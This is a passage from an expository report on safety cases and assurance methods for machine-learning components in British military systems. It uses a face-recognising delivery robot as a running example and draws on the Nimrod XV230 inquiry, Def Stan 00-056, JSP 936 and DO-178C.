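    - Claim 4 (requirements): It is enough if the network mistakes at most one stranger in 20,000 for the recipient.
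      - Evidence: The calculation, counts of passers-by on trial walks, and a review by soldiers who know the town.
    - Claim 5 (data): The training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to develop such a network.
      - Evidence: Comparisons of synthetic and real photographs, counts of images in each condition, and checks on the labels.
    - Claim 6 (model): The developers chose and trained the network suitably.
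      - Evidence: The development log and the internal test results.
    - Claim 7 (tests): The network meets the requirement on people and streets that are new to it.
      - Evidence: No wrong match among 60,000 strangers in photographs that a separate team collected.
      - Evidence: A deliberate search for failures, with lookalikes, masks and bad light.
    - Claim 8 (deployment): The network performs as well on the robot as it did in the laboratory.
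      - Evidence: The same tests on the robot's own camera and computer, and a check that the package stays locked if the infrared sensor dies.

One in 1,000 multiplied by one in 100 gives the target of one in 100,000. If the robot examines 20 strangers per delivery, a false-match rate of one in 20,000 per stranger gives a rate of about one in 1,000 per delivery. By the rule used earlier for error-free trials, testers need about 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 strangers without an error to have 95% confidence in the per-stranger rate.

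Supporters of this method say its advantage is that reviewers can challenge the reasoning from evidence to safety. Suppose the separate team could collect photographs of only 3,000 strangers, and the network made no mistakes on them. This result would show only that the error rate is probably below one in 1,000 per stranger, though it would look impressive in a test report. With 20 strangers on each delivery, the robot might pick the wrong person once in 50 deliveries, and the tag would reduce that to one wrong delivery in 5,000. The reviewer can see that the evidence falls short of the target by a factor of 20, and can ask for more photographs or a better lock.

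A reviewer who knows the town might object to the assumption under Claim 1 instead, because the recipient's brother looks like him and often stands beside him, within range of his tag. If the tag stopped only nine wrong matches in ten, the rate would be one wrong delivery in 10,000, ten times the target. Someone who read the assumption might notice this problem, which no photograph would have revealed.

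Claim 7 needs two kinds of test. The hard cases that Paterson and colleagues recommend are good for finding failures, but testing on a set full of lookalikes does not measure the error rate on an ordinary street. To support the figure of one in 20,000, testers also need a sample that resembles the street. If the program demanded that rate separately in each of ten conditions, such as rain, they would need 600,000 strangers.

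### The system around the network

The outline deals with one hazard, but the robots could also walk into traffic or drop a package that explodes. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a companion to AMLAS by York researchers, addresses the whole system. It begins with the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then divides this into one claim about operation inside a defined context and another about operation outside it.

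SACE has eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to keep those scenarios from ending in harm. The concept might require the robots to keep to the pavement and to lock the package whenever they lose track of their position. The engineers then derive safety requirements, check the design against them, manage hazardous failures, plan for times when the system leaves its operating context, and verify the result. They repeat the argument at each level of the design, from the robot to the recognition subsystem. SACE stops at the individual component, where AMLAS takes over for the network and ordinary software methods for the lock. SACE therefore produces the requirement that AMLAS takes as an input, such as one wrong match in 1,000 deliveries.

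In the diagrams, black squares mark points where the engineers must argue separately that something is good enough to rely on. One is beside the list of hazardous scenarios. A safety case that handles every listed scenario proves little if a fatal one is missing from the list, so the engineers must explain how they looked for scenarios and why they believe the list is complete.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", which they call extremely challenging. They cover work done before the system enters service, although some of it concerns later operation. They also consider one autonomous system at a time and do not explicitly cover several working together. The delivery robots must reach the same person at the same moment, so the team would need a further argument about how one robot's error affects the other.

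Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The templates cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a learned sensor, a safety monitor, and changes to the system over time. The sensor template bases confidence on real and simulated trials and on how the developers built the component. This is close to Claims 5 to 7 of the outline.

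The monitor template adds an architecture in which separate guards monitor the environment, the health of the equipment and the system's behaviour, and trigger a recovery if something is wrong. On the robots, the first guard might detect heavy rain, the second a dead infrared sensor, and the third a robot walking towards somebody in the wrong street. An engineer can write rules for each of these without knowing what the recipient looks like, so a reviewer can inspect most of the code. The argument then depends on whether the guards would detect the failures that matter. None of these three would detect the network mistaking the recipient's brother for the recipient on a calm, dry evening.

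The templates also require engineers to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step that links them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which the robot approached the wrong man. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as test and training photographs that came from the same street. Engineers write the doubt into the argument, then answer it with further claims and evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues developed this idea as part of a method called Assurance 2.0, and tried it at two workshops with experts from British defence, the United States and Germany.

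Paterson and colleagues object that templates of this kind do not tell developers how to connect the argument to their daily work on data and training. The objection is fair, but AMLAS and the templates complement each other more than they conflict. Engineers could take the activities from AMLAS and the habit of recording doubts from the templates, which Bloomfield and colleagues intended as support for the user's own reasoning.

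### What British defence requires now

The Ministry of Defence published Issue 8 of its safety management standard, now numbered Def Stan 00-056, on 14 October 2023, and this appears to be the current issue. The main change replaced "should" with "shall" throughout so that contractors could not treat requirements as suggestions. A program can still remove requirements that do not apply to its contract. Only officials on the government's side, now called accountable persons, can judge whether a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

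The contractor must show that it has met each safety requirement and be able to trace each one back to the hazard or rule it came from and forward into the design. In a note, the ministry accepts that this tracing may be impossible for machine learning. The contractor must then offer "alternative arguments" that it has implemented the requirement, so that the log of hazards remains valid. The ministry leaves the choice of method open, and AMLAS is one way to supply such an argument. The ministry's notes are brief and leave nearly all the work to the contractor, but given these notes, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) put it too strongly when they write in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* that the latest version of the standard does not address AI.

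The standard also applies to the many foreign weapons Britain buys. A contractor may follow a different standard if that standard's safety requirements are equivalent and the evidence supports the safety arguments equally well, but must make up any shortfall. If an American missile arrived with a finished MIL-STD-882E task list, someone would therefore have to explain what the completed tasks show about its safety.

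The official who accepts the risk may never read the whole argument. The ministry treats the safety case as part of a larger body of records, and says the contractor may not have to deliver either one. The official receives a safety case report, which presents the main points at a given time. If the ministry appoints an independent safety auditor, the auditor has a right to reasonable access to the underlying records. For the robots, the auditor would be best placed to discover that 57,000 of the 60,000 photographs were edited copies of the other 3,000.

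The ministry's own project teams also have to follow a directive on AI. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory rule and "should" a recommendation. The compulsory rules include these:

- Teams must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of any software requirement that the component learns to satisfy.
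- They must keep separate data for training, testing and verification.
- They must demonstrate the component throughout its intended operating conditions, including the edges, and demonstrate that it behaves safely outside them.
- They must monitor both the conditions and the component's performance after it enters service.

Several of the directive's rules that matter most to an assurance argument are only recommendations, including that teams show their data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and that they provide evidence that their testing was sufficient. The four data properties come from a 2021 survey, co-written by Paterson, that became the starting point for the York method, AMLAS, so a team that follows AMLAS will meet much of the directive. For safety-related systems, the directive also calls, where appropriate, for compliance with Def Stan 00-056, which requires evidence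 rather than only recommending it.

The directive allows a useful argument that AMLAS users might overlook. If a learned component replaces a person, a team may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. For the robots, the team would need to know how often a soldier carrying the package gives it to the wrong person. The directive also goes further than the York example by requiring teams to consider an enemy who tries to fool the component. The argument for the robots would have to cover a man wearing a mask of the recipient, who would not appear in a random sample of strangers. The directive forbids teams from using AI where such problems create too much risk.

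In the directive's cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the directive as in many ways the ideal end state, since many of the supporting tools were still in development. In a later report, the ministry called it the principal policy framework for AI in defence. A second part contains guidance, but the public cannot currently read it, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards.

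It is less clear whether Britain has enough people who can judge these arguments. In the Royal Navy, the teams responsible for equipment defend their safety cases before the Naval Authority, which certifies the equipment. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue that those teams cannot assess learned systems with the usual certification for software, and that the Navy's training authorities know how to train sailors but not how to check training data. They propose a third kind of certification, for equipment that is "safe to operate itself safely". They were still testing the idea in interviews with officers, developers and officials when they wrote the paper.

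### Where engineers have used AMLAS

No armed force appears to have published a complete AMLAS safety case for a weapon or vehicle, although US Navy researchers have drawn on the method. The only defence use Paterson and colleagues cite is its influence on Dstl guidance. Barker and colleagues considered AMLAS for naval autonomy and judged that it is not yet tailored to the highest levels of assurance, such as those for collision avoidance on an uncrewed ship. They still regard a safety case as the foundation, and they offer their own method, which extends an industrial standard for safety electronics, as a source of evidence for the safety case.

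The civilian applications are closer to military problems than they might seem. Borg and colleagues built a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, which is nearly the same task as the supply truck's. According to Paterson and colleagues, Borg's team reported that context and safety requirements were especially important, added simulation to the evaluation, and stressed the need to go through the stages repeatedly.

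Hawkins and others applied all six stages to a system that raises wildfire alerts. They organised the argument around two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. Reducing one usually means accepting more of the other. The robots' network has the same trade-off between picking a stranger and overlooking the recipient.

Festor and colleagues applied the method outside its intended domain. Their system recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards rather than labelled examples. The first two stages were the hardest because patients and treatments vary so much that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work together to decide what an unsafe treatment was and how the program's advice could lead to one.

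The best evidence about what happens later comes from an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Once the system was in clinical trials and use, the team found hazards that they had not identified during design. In one, the system correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map, which could mislead the doctor reading it. The team had to revisit the hazard analysis on which the first stage depends.

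In the sepsis and braking projects, deciding what "safe" required was harder than training the model. This supports Paterson and colleagues' emphasis on the first two stages. They acknowledge open questions about how to set precise safety metrics, justify the data requirements from a safety point of view, and monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid. The applications show that engineers outside York can use the method, but none shows that systems with an AMLAS argument fail less often than systems without one. Comparable evidence is also missing for the American tasks.

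### Access to data and training

AMLAS depends on evidence that only the developer has. Engineers need the development data and logs of how the data were collected and altered and what decisions were made during training. They also need to start early, because a developer who kept no log cannot honestly recreate one two years later.

Military buyers often lack this access. If the robots' contractor buys a face-recognition network from a company that will not disclose its training photographs, Claims 5 and 6 have almost no evidence, and the argument rests on the tests in Claim 7, the deployment checks and the lock. The engineers could still make a case, but they would need the full 60,000 strangers and could not explain a failure by looking at the training data. The York example has a similar problem, because its stop-sign detector starts with parameters from a truck, and its engineers may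 never have seen the data used to train those parameters. Paterson and colleagues also exclude large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, from their main concern, and companies usually keep the training data for those systems private.

The ministry anticipated some of this in JSP 936. Whoever owns the risk of reusing an existing model must first be satisfied that they have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Suppliers who build on other companies' software must give compelling arguments that it has not undermined confidence in the result, and teams must document where all training and test data came from. But the directive says only that contracts "should consider" access to the data and algorithms, so a project team can still sign a contract that doesn't give the ministry that access.

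## How an argument can be accepted on weak evidence

A project team can receive a well-organized safety case without being able to see the developer's data. Engineers can diagram the whole argument, with a box for every claim, before anyone has taken a test photograph, and the diagram looks much the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. A reviewer therefore has to judge separately whether the argument is logical, whether its evidence is sufficient and how much confidence it deserves.

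### Logic, evidence and confidence

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, recommends using logic to test the steps that join claims to one another. Those steps should be simple enough that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. The evidence at the ends of the tree's branches concerns the real system, so he recommends assessing it with epistemology, the study of what entitles people to believe something.

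The argument for the delivery robots is logically valid. The error rates claimed for the network and the radio tag multiply to the target, but they would do so even if both rates were guesses.

Suppose the program relaxes its requirement and allows the network to mistake at most one stranger in 1,000 for the recipient. Testers show it 3,000 photographs of strangers, and it makes no mistakes. With 95% confidence, the error rate is then at most 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the evidence just meets the claim. But this limit holds only if the photographs are an independent, random sample of the people and conditions the robots will meet. If the developers generated the 3,000 images by computer, the diagram would still have "no errors in 3,000 images" in the bottom box, but the limit would apply to computer-generated people rather than the people the robots will meet.

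| What the 3,000 error-free images were | Highest error rate in the streets that the test leaves open |
|---|---|
| All real, sampled from the streets the robots will use | 0.1% |
| 300 real and 2,700 synthetic | 1%, counting only the real ones |
| All real, none in rain, though a tenth of strangers will appear in rain | 10.1%, if the network always fails in rain |
| All synthetic | No limit |

The third row is calculated as 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%. Nobody expects the network to fail on every wet night, but the test provides no evidence against it. A contractor working under MIL-STD-882E could mark the safety testing "complete" for all four rows, so a task list would not reveal this fault either. An argument has a natural place for the missing claim that the images resemble the streets, but someone still has to include it.

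One test result supports several claims, each with a different level of confidence. If a system makes no errors on 3,000 real images, testers can have 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%, 99% confidence that it is below about 0.15%, and 99.9% confidence that it is below about 0.23%. A reviewer who wants more confidence must accept a weaker claim or ask for more images. These percentages are valid only if the images represent the streets. If the reviewer sees one chance in five that they do not, and treats the 95% as a degree of belief, confidence in the 0.1% limit falls to about 0.8 × 95%, or 76%.

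### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft is a well-documented example of one that reviewers accepted when it should have failed. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had met a very hot air pipe, most probably after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. The makers had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and added to that system in about 1979, and the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989.

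From September 2002, British regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, to identify and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the inquiry report quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The safety case presented the aircraft as safe.

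Haddon-Cave writes in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of his findings, that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot air pipe, was among those left both open and unclassified. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems only vaguely recommended further work.

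Several people could have noticed. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

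In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The change to H73 shows that an argument's logic can improve when its evidence does not. While a catastrophic hazard was open, nobody could validly conclude that the engineers had dealt with every hazard. Once the project team had called the hazard tolerable, that conclusion followed, although the pipe and the fuel had not moved.

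Financial pressure and reorganisation distracted the people in charge. The inquiry report's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* records a 3% budget cut at the ministry between 2000 and 2003 and a target for its logistics organisation to save 20% of output costs over roughly five years. But Haddon-Cave put most weight on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

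Thirty years of flying without such a fire is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, T/(T + t), gives a fleet with that record a 30/40, or 75%, chance of going another ten years without one, if every possible frequency of fires seemed equally likely at the start. Few officials would knowingly accept a one-in-four chance of losing a crew that way in a decade. Engineers with good reason to think the design sound could justify a much better figure, and the safety case was meant to establish whether they had such reason. The 30 years were also a poor guide to later flying, because the aircraft had aged, acquired new refuelling equipment and begun to be used much more heavily. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, an incident that Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

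People had complained before the accident that nobody examined the substance of safety cases. Haddon-Cave cites Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors concentrated on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that the method itself encourages such failures. One of her criticisms is that it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. An engineer whose job is to show that the robots are safe will look for tests that could support that conclusion. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) likens this criticism to Haddon-Cave's findings, and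 he did complain that military safety cases were used to argue that equipment was safe when they should have been used to examine what might make it unsafe.

The bias can do harm without any dishonesty. Suppose the robots' developers train 20 versions of the network, each of which mistakes one stranger in 1,000 for the recipient. Each version has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 3,000 photographs, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 makes none. If the developers submit that version with its perfect score, every figure in the safety case is accurate, but the score is no longer good evidence for the 0.1% limit. A reviewer could discover this by asking how many versions the developers had tried on the same photographs, and could correct it by testing the chosen version on 3,000 new photographs.

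Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend the method but also treat this risk as a credible criticism. They reject some other criticisms, such as the belief that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development.

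Engineers who follow a task list face the same temptation, since they too choose their test images. The American procedure gives them some protection because it starts with a search for what could go wrong, but the York methods, AMLAS and SACE, also start from hazards. Leveson's objection applies most strongly to a safety case whose writers start with the main claim and then collect support for it, as the writers of the Nimrod safety case came close to doing.

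Leveson's evidence on accidents is less persuasive. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil and gas, have had much higher accident rates. Offshore crews work with flammable gas and heavy machinery far from help, so they would probably have more accidents than most workers under any rules. Governments are also more likely to demand safety cases from industries that have already had disasters. A fairer comparison would look at the same kind of platform with and without safety cases.

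The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. Haddon-Cave found such a culture but recommended that the ministry keep safety cases. In 2017 he called them "invaluable tools".

### Fallacies in safety arguments

A fallacy is a step that persuades people without supporting the conclusion. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, listed seven traps for writers of safety cases, and Haddon-Cave repeated the list in his speech. Several are fallacies in practice. In one, engineers claim that they have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refer the reader to a hazard log whose details are much less reassuring. In another, they explain away a known defect because redesign would cost too much. For example, the robots' developers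 might admit that the network fails in heavy rain but add that it seldom rains.

Kelly also warned that coloured, linked diagrams can make both their makers and their readers overconfident, although the number of boxes has no bearing on the quality of the reasoning. Haddon-Cave said he had seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

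Synthetic data makes it easy to build a circular argument for a learned component. Engineers may argue that the images are realistic because the network does well on them, and that the network is good because it does well on realistic images. A program that checks argument diagrams could detect the circularity if the engineers drew it as a loop, but they would probably put the two claims in separate branches and word them differently.

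A term can also change meaning from one box to the next. Testers may report an "error rate" of 0.1% per stranger, and an engineer higher up may read it as the rate per delivery. With 20 strangers on each trip, the true rate per delivery is about 2%. Each box is correct by itself, and a reviewer who checks only that the numbers match will accept both.

An argument from ignorance treats a failure to find a problem as proof that no problem exists. The Army's automated search for unwanted turns in a simulated car found them only in situations outside the simulation's normal limits. That was favorable evidence about the simulated car, but it did not prove that a real car would never turn unexpectedly. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if one existed, so a safety case should state what the searchers tried and whether the same method had found faults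 elsewhere.

### Whether safety cases work

Habli and colleagues point out that people could ask whether any safety activity is effective and worth its cost, and that for most activities nobody has answered the question. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four other complaints about safety cases from earlier research: engineers have little guidance on how to construct effective arguments, confirmation bias is common, the value of a case depends on the regulator's culture, and the method captures confidence and uncertainty poorly. The study itself examined practitioners' opinions, which can reveal where the work is slow or confusing, but reviewers cannot report flaws they did not notice.

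A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could plant a known flaw in the documents for a fictional system, such as synthetic photographs described only as "test images". Half the reviewers would receive a safety case, and the other half would receive the same evidence as ordinary test reports. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other would typically find the flaw, the researchers would need about 90 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Recruiting 180 people qualified to review military software would be hard. Even if one format clearly helped reviewers find more flaws, its effect on mishaps would remain unknown.

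The Nimrod crash cannot settle the question either, because investigators studied the aircraft's safety case only because it crashed. If another safety case had led engineers to move a fuel pipe and no accident followed, no inquiry would have recorded the success. The crash shows that an expensive safety case can miss an obvious danger, but not how often this happens.

Civil airliners have the best record, and their makers work under process standards. Rushby writes that software has caused no crashes of modern commercial aircraft, though it has carried out bad requirements. His example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after a control function repeatedly pushed the nose down. The function was meant to act only when a sensor showed a steep angle to the airflow and an accelerometer showed high forces. Boeing later removed the second condition, so one faulty sensor could trigger the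 function in ordinary flight. As far as Rushby knew, the software met its requirements. Evidence of that, however good, could not support the separate claim that the requirements were safe.

The robots' argument could have the same gap. Excellent test results for the network would not correct a mistake in the calculation that set the limit of one error per 20,000 strangers.

### Writing down the doubts

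One remedy is to make engineers record and answer defeaters, as Bloomfield and colleagues do in their templates. For the 3,000 images, an engineer would write "the images are synthetic" beside the inference from the test results to performance on real streets. The team would then have to weaken the claim or remove the doubt, for example by showing that the network makes errors at similar rates on matched real and synthetic images.

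Assurance 2.0, which Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, makes this systematic. It requires the steps between claims to be indefeasible, meaning that no further fact should overturn them. The step from "the network recognises people in our images" to "the network recognises people in the street" fails this test because the images are synthetic. Once engineers add the side claim that the images represent the street, the logic is sound, and the weak evidence is visible as a claim without support.

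Recording a doubt is of little use if nobody has to act on it. BAE Systems in effect recorded its doubts as open hazards, in reports that the project team did not read carefully and QinetiQ did not read at all. A better rule would forbid anyone to sign while a serious doubt remains open, and require whoever closes one to state the new evidence. Under that rule, the project team could still have rated H73 as tolerable, but it would have had to explain what it had learned since BAE Systems left the hazard open.

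Engineers can record only the doubts that occur to them, so a team with no experience of infrared cameras may never ask how cold rain affects them. For this reason, Haddon-Cave wanted operators and maintainers to have a major role in writing safety cases.

Haddon-Cave also wanted the documents to be short, which makes it harder to record every doubt. A complete Assurance 2.0 argument for the robots might have hundreds of boxes, and an official could miss the doubt about the images as easily as the Nimrod team missed H73. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Engineers could keep the full argument for specialists and give the official a page that lists the most serious unresolved doubts first.

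### Independent challenge and modest claims

Reviewers with no stake in the answer may see what the writers missed. One of the traps Kelly lists is having no one with the skill to challenge assumptions. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the work. Independent review helps if the reviewer has a defined job, time to read the reports, and the authority to refuse to sign.

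For the robots, the challenger would do better to gather new evidence than to reread the developer's. If the network misidentifies one real stranger in 100, testing it on photographs of 300 people in the town has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. One photographer could take the pictures in a few days, and an official would learn more from the test than from another review of 3,000 synthetic pictures.

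A buyer can also set minimum evidence in advance, such as 3,000 real photographs that the developers have never seen, and could use required tasks as a minimum in the same way. A minimum protects against obviously weak evidence. But contractors will aim for the minimum, and 3,000 photographs of 50 people would satisfy a carelessly worded rule.

Safety cases also become easier to challenge when their claims are modest. In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases" to draw attention to managing risk, and he agreed with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that engineers should argue that "the risks are controlled".

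*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, also contains an example of a modest claim. The claim that every member of an aircrew is qualified would probably be false, because training units fly with unqualified people on board. The manual instead uses the claim that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor, which is realistic and can be supported. If the annual plan does not allocate enough flying hours for crews to stay in practice, the claim that they are competent fails and the argument that depends on it "unravels". A reviewer can check the number of hours much more easily than a general assurance of competence.

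Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed services to write safety cases in-house. In 2017 he described the Nimrod safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer, but his own inquiry had attributed its last phase to the ministry's project team, which classed H73 as tolerable. Staff who know the aircraft would probably write a better safety case, but the Nimrod example does not show that moving the work into the ministry is enough.

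### Putting numbers on confidence

Some researchers would like engineers to calculate how much confidence a whole argument deserves by assigning a number to each claim and combining the numbers up the tree. The result depends heavily on how the numbers are combined. Suppose four of the robots' claims deserve 99% confidence, and the claim that the images represent the street deserves 10%. An average gives 81%, which hides the weak claim. Multiplication gives just under 10%, which seems about right if all five claims are needed and independent. But multiplication tends to give more detailed arguments lower scores. An argument with 50 claims at 99% each scores about 61%, and its writers could raise the score by merging claims without gathering any new evidence.

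A calculation is more useful when it compares how probable one piece of evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a good network mistakes one stranger in 20,000 for the recipient and a bad one mistakes one in 500. On 3,000 real photographs of strangers, the good network has about an 86% chance of making no errors and the bad one about 0.25%, so a perfect score is about 350 times as probable from the good network. If both networks recognise synthetic people perfectly, a perfect score on synthetic images is equally probable from either, so it doesn't help the reviewer determine which one is on the robot.

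Rushby describes a calculation, due to the researchers Strigini, Povyakalo and Bishop, that shows how confidence gained from inspecting a system's design increases the value of testing. Let *c* be the engineers' confidence that the system has no faults at all, and *q* the chance of failure on each use if it does have one. After *m* uses without failure, the probability of surviving another *k* is

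[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^(m + k)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^m]

Nobody knows *q*, the probability that a faulty system fails on each use, so the engineers assume the value that gives the lowest probability of survival. If their prior confidence *c* that the system has no faults is 90%, the probability that it survives ten times as many further uses as they have already seen without failure is still at least about 93%. If *c* is only 50%, this lower bound drops to about 60%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no such prior confidence, gives about 9%.

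This could explain how officials can reasonably approve critical software after a few thousand hours of testing, and it suits the program that controls the robots' package lock, which might contain no faults. But the network's developers expect it to occasionally misidentify a stranger, so *c* is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Rushby accepts that self-driving cars will sometimes fail and that prior confidence in them will be lower than in conventional systems, but he argues that without some assurance drawn from the design, a million safe miles give only weak confidence in the next million.

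The result also depends on an honest value for *c*, which the formula does not supply. Before September 2006, the people who thought the Nimrod was safe anyway might have offered 99%. Requiring a number can force engineers to state their confidence and let others dispute it, but an official who sees "93%" in a report may not realise that it started as somebody's opinion.

### Needing less evidence about the learned component

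Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose relying less on the learned component. They agree that nobody can currently understand one thoroughly by inspecting it, and they think testing alone is insufficient for more than everyday risks. They would therefore surround the component with several layers of simpler guards, so that one mistake does not cause harm.

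The robots' tag is such a guard. Suppose reviewers decide that the evidence supports only the weak claim that the network picks a stranger in at most one delivery in 50. To keep wrong deliveries to one in 100,000, the lock would have to let through at most one wrong match in 2,000. Testers could support that with about 6,000 trials in which the lock never opened wrongly, and they could also inspect its code. The program would then need much less evidence about faces, but it would depend more on the assumption that strangers who fool the network are not standing next to the recipient.

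Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A self-driving truck cannot brake for a soldier until something has detected the soldier. A second detector built on different principles may help, but evidence that the two rarely fail together is as hard to collect as evidence about either one alone.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for the causes of the remaining uncertainty. They recommend causal models, which describe how conditions in the environment and the system produce particular effects, so that engineers can make more rigorous claims about whether their requirements are complete. For the robots, such a model might show that rain wets the lens, makes people put up their hoods and makes their clothing look cooler in the infrared image. The engineers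 could then see that test photographs with drops on the lens but no hoods cover only some of rain's effects.

Burton and colleagues claim only that their combination of methods may narrow the gap with conventional systems. They expect some uncertainty to remain because the environment and the system are both complex, and they want engineers to revisit the argument repeatedly and be open about how strong its claims are. An official who receives such a case for the robots would read that the 0.1% limit came from dry streets, that nobody had tested the network in heavy rain, and that the program proposed to keep the robots indoors when it rained.

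## Combining required tasks with an explicit argument

An official who reads such a case learns where the evidence is lacking, but an argument alone does not require the contractor to gather any particular evidence. A task list does, although it leaves the official to work out why the results should be enough. Several groups have tried to combine the two. They start from the idea that the writers of task standards already rely on an argument, usually unstated, which is roughly that doing the tasks well justifies enough confidence to field the software.

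### The argument behind an aviation standard

Holloway (2015) noted in *Explicate ’78* that compliance with DO-178B, the standard that the Hercules developers had followed, had been the main route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades. Holloway, a NASA researcher, wanted to find the argument behind the next edition, DO-178C, which appeared in December 2011. Holloway and Graydon (2018) set that argument out in full in a longer report of the same title, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They kept to the standard's wording, did not guess at reasons its writers had not given, and finished the whole argument before judging it.

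Level D covers the least dangerous software for which DO-178C sets any objectives. Simplified, the argument for it runs as follows:

- Claim: The software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.
  - Reasoning: A separate safety process has supplied sound requirements, so software that meets them is safe.
  - Claim: The software requirements faithfully carry over the requirements set for the system.
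    - Evidence: Reviews showing that they comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced back to them.
  - Claim: The finished program meets the software requirements.
    - Evidence: Results showing that it complies with them, is robust, and works on the aircraft's own computer, among other things.

Planning, configuration management and quality assurance give a reviewer reason to trust the evidence that the program is right, but they do not themselves show that it is. Holloway and Graydon therefore put them in a second, "confidence" argument, attached to the argument that the program is right.

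The top step of the argument assumes that someone else has already got the requirements right, because correct software is safe only if they are. Boeing had not got them right for the 737 MAX. Holloway and Graydon think the written argument makes this assumption clear, whereas it is so hard to see in the text of the standard that some critics seem unaware of it. The reconstruction also shows that a learned component causes trouble for the second claim, which needs software requirements detailed enough to check a program against. The requirements for the robots' network are mostly implicit in its training data.

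Holloway and Graydon often found no reason for a step. For instance, nothing in the standard or its supporting documents explains why compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are enough for Level D, so Holloway and Graydon could write only that they are. When the committee behind DO-178C tried to write a full rationale, its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about which levels each objective belonged to. People with different reasons can sign the same list, but an engineer who later wants to replace an item on it has nothing to measure the replacement against.

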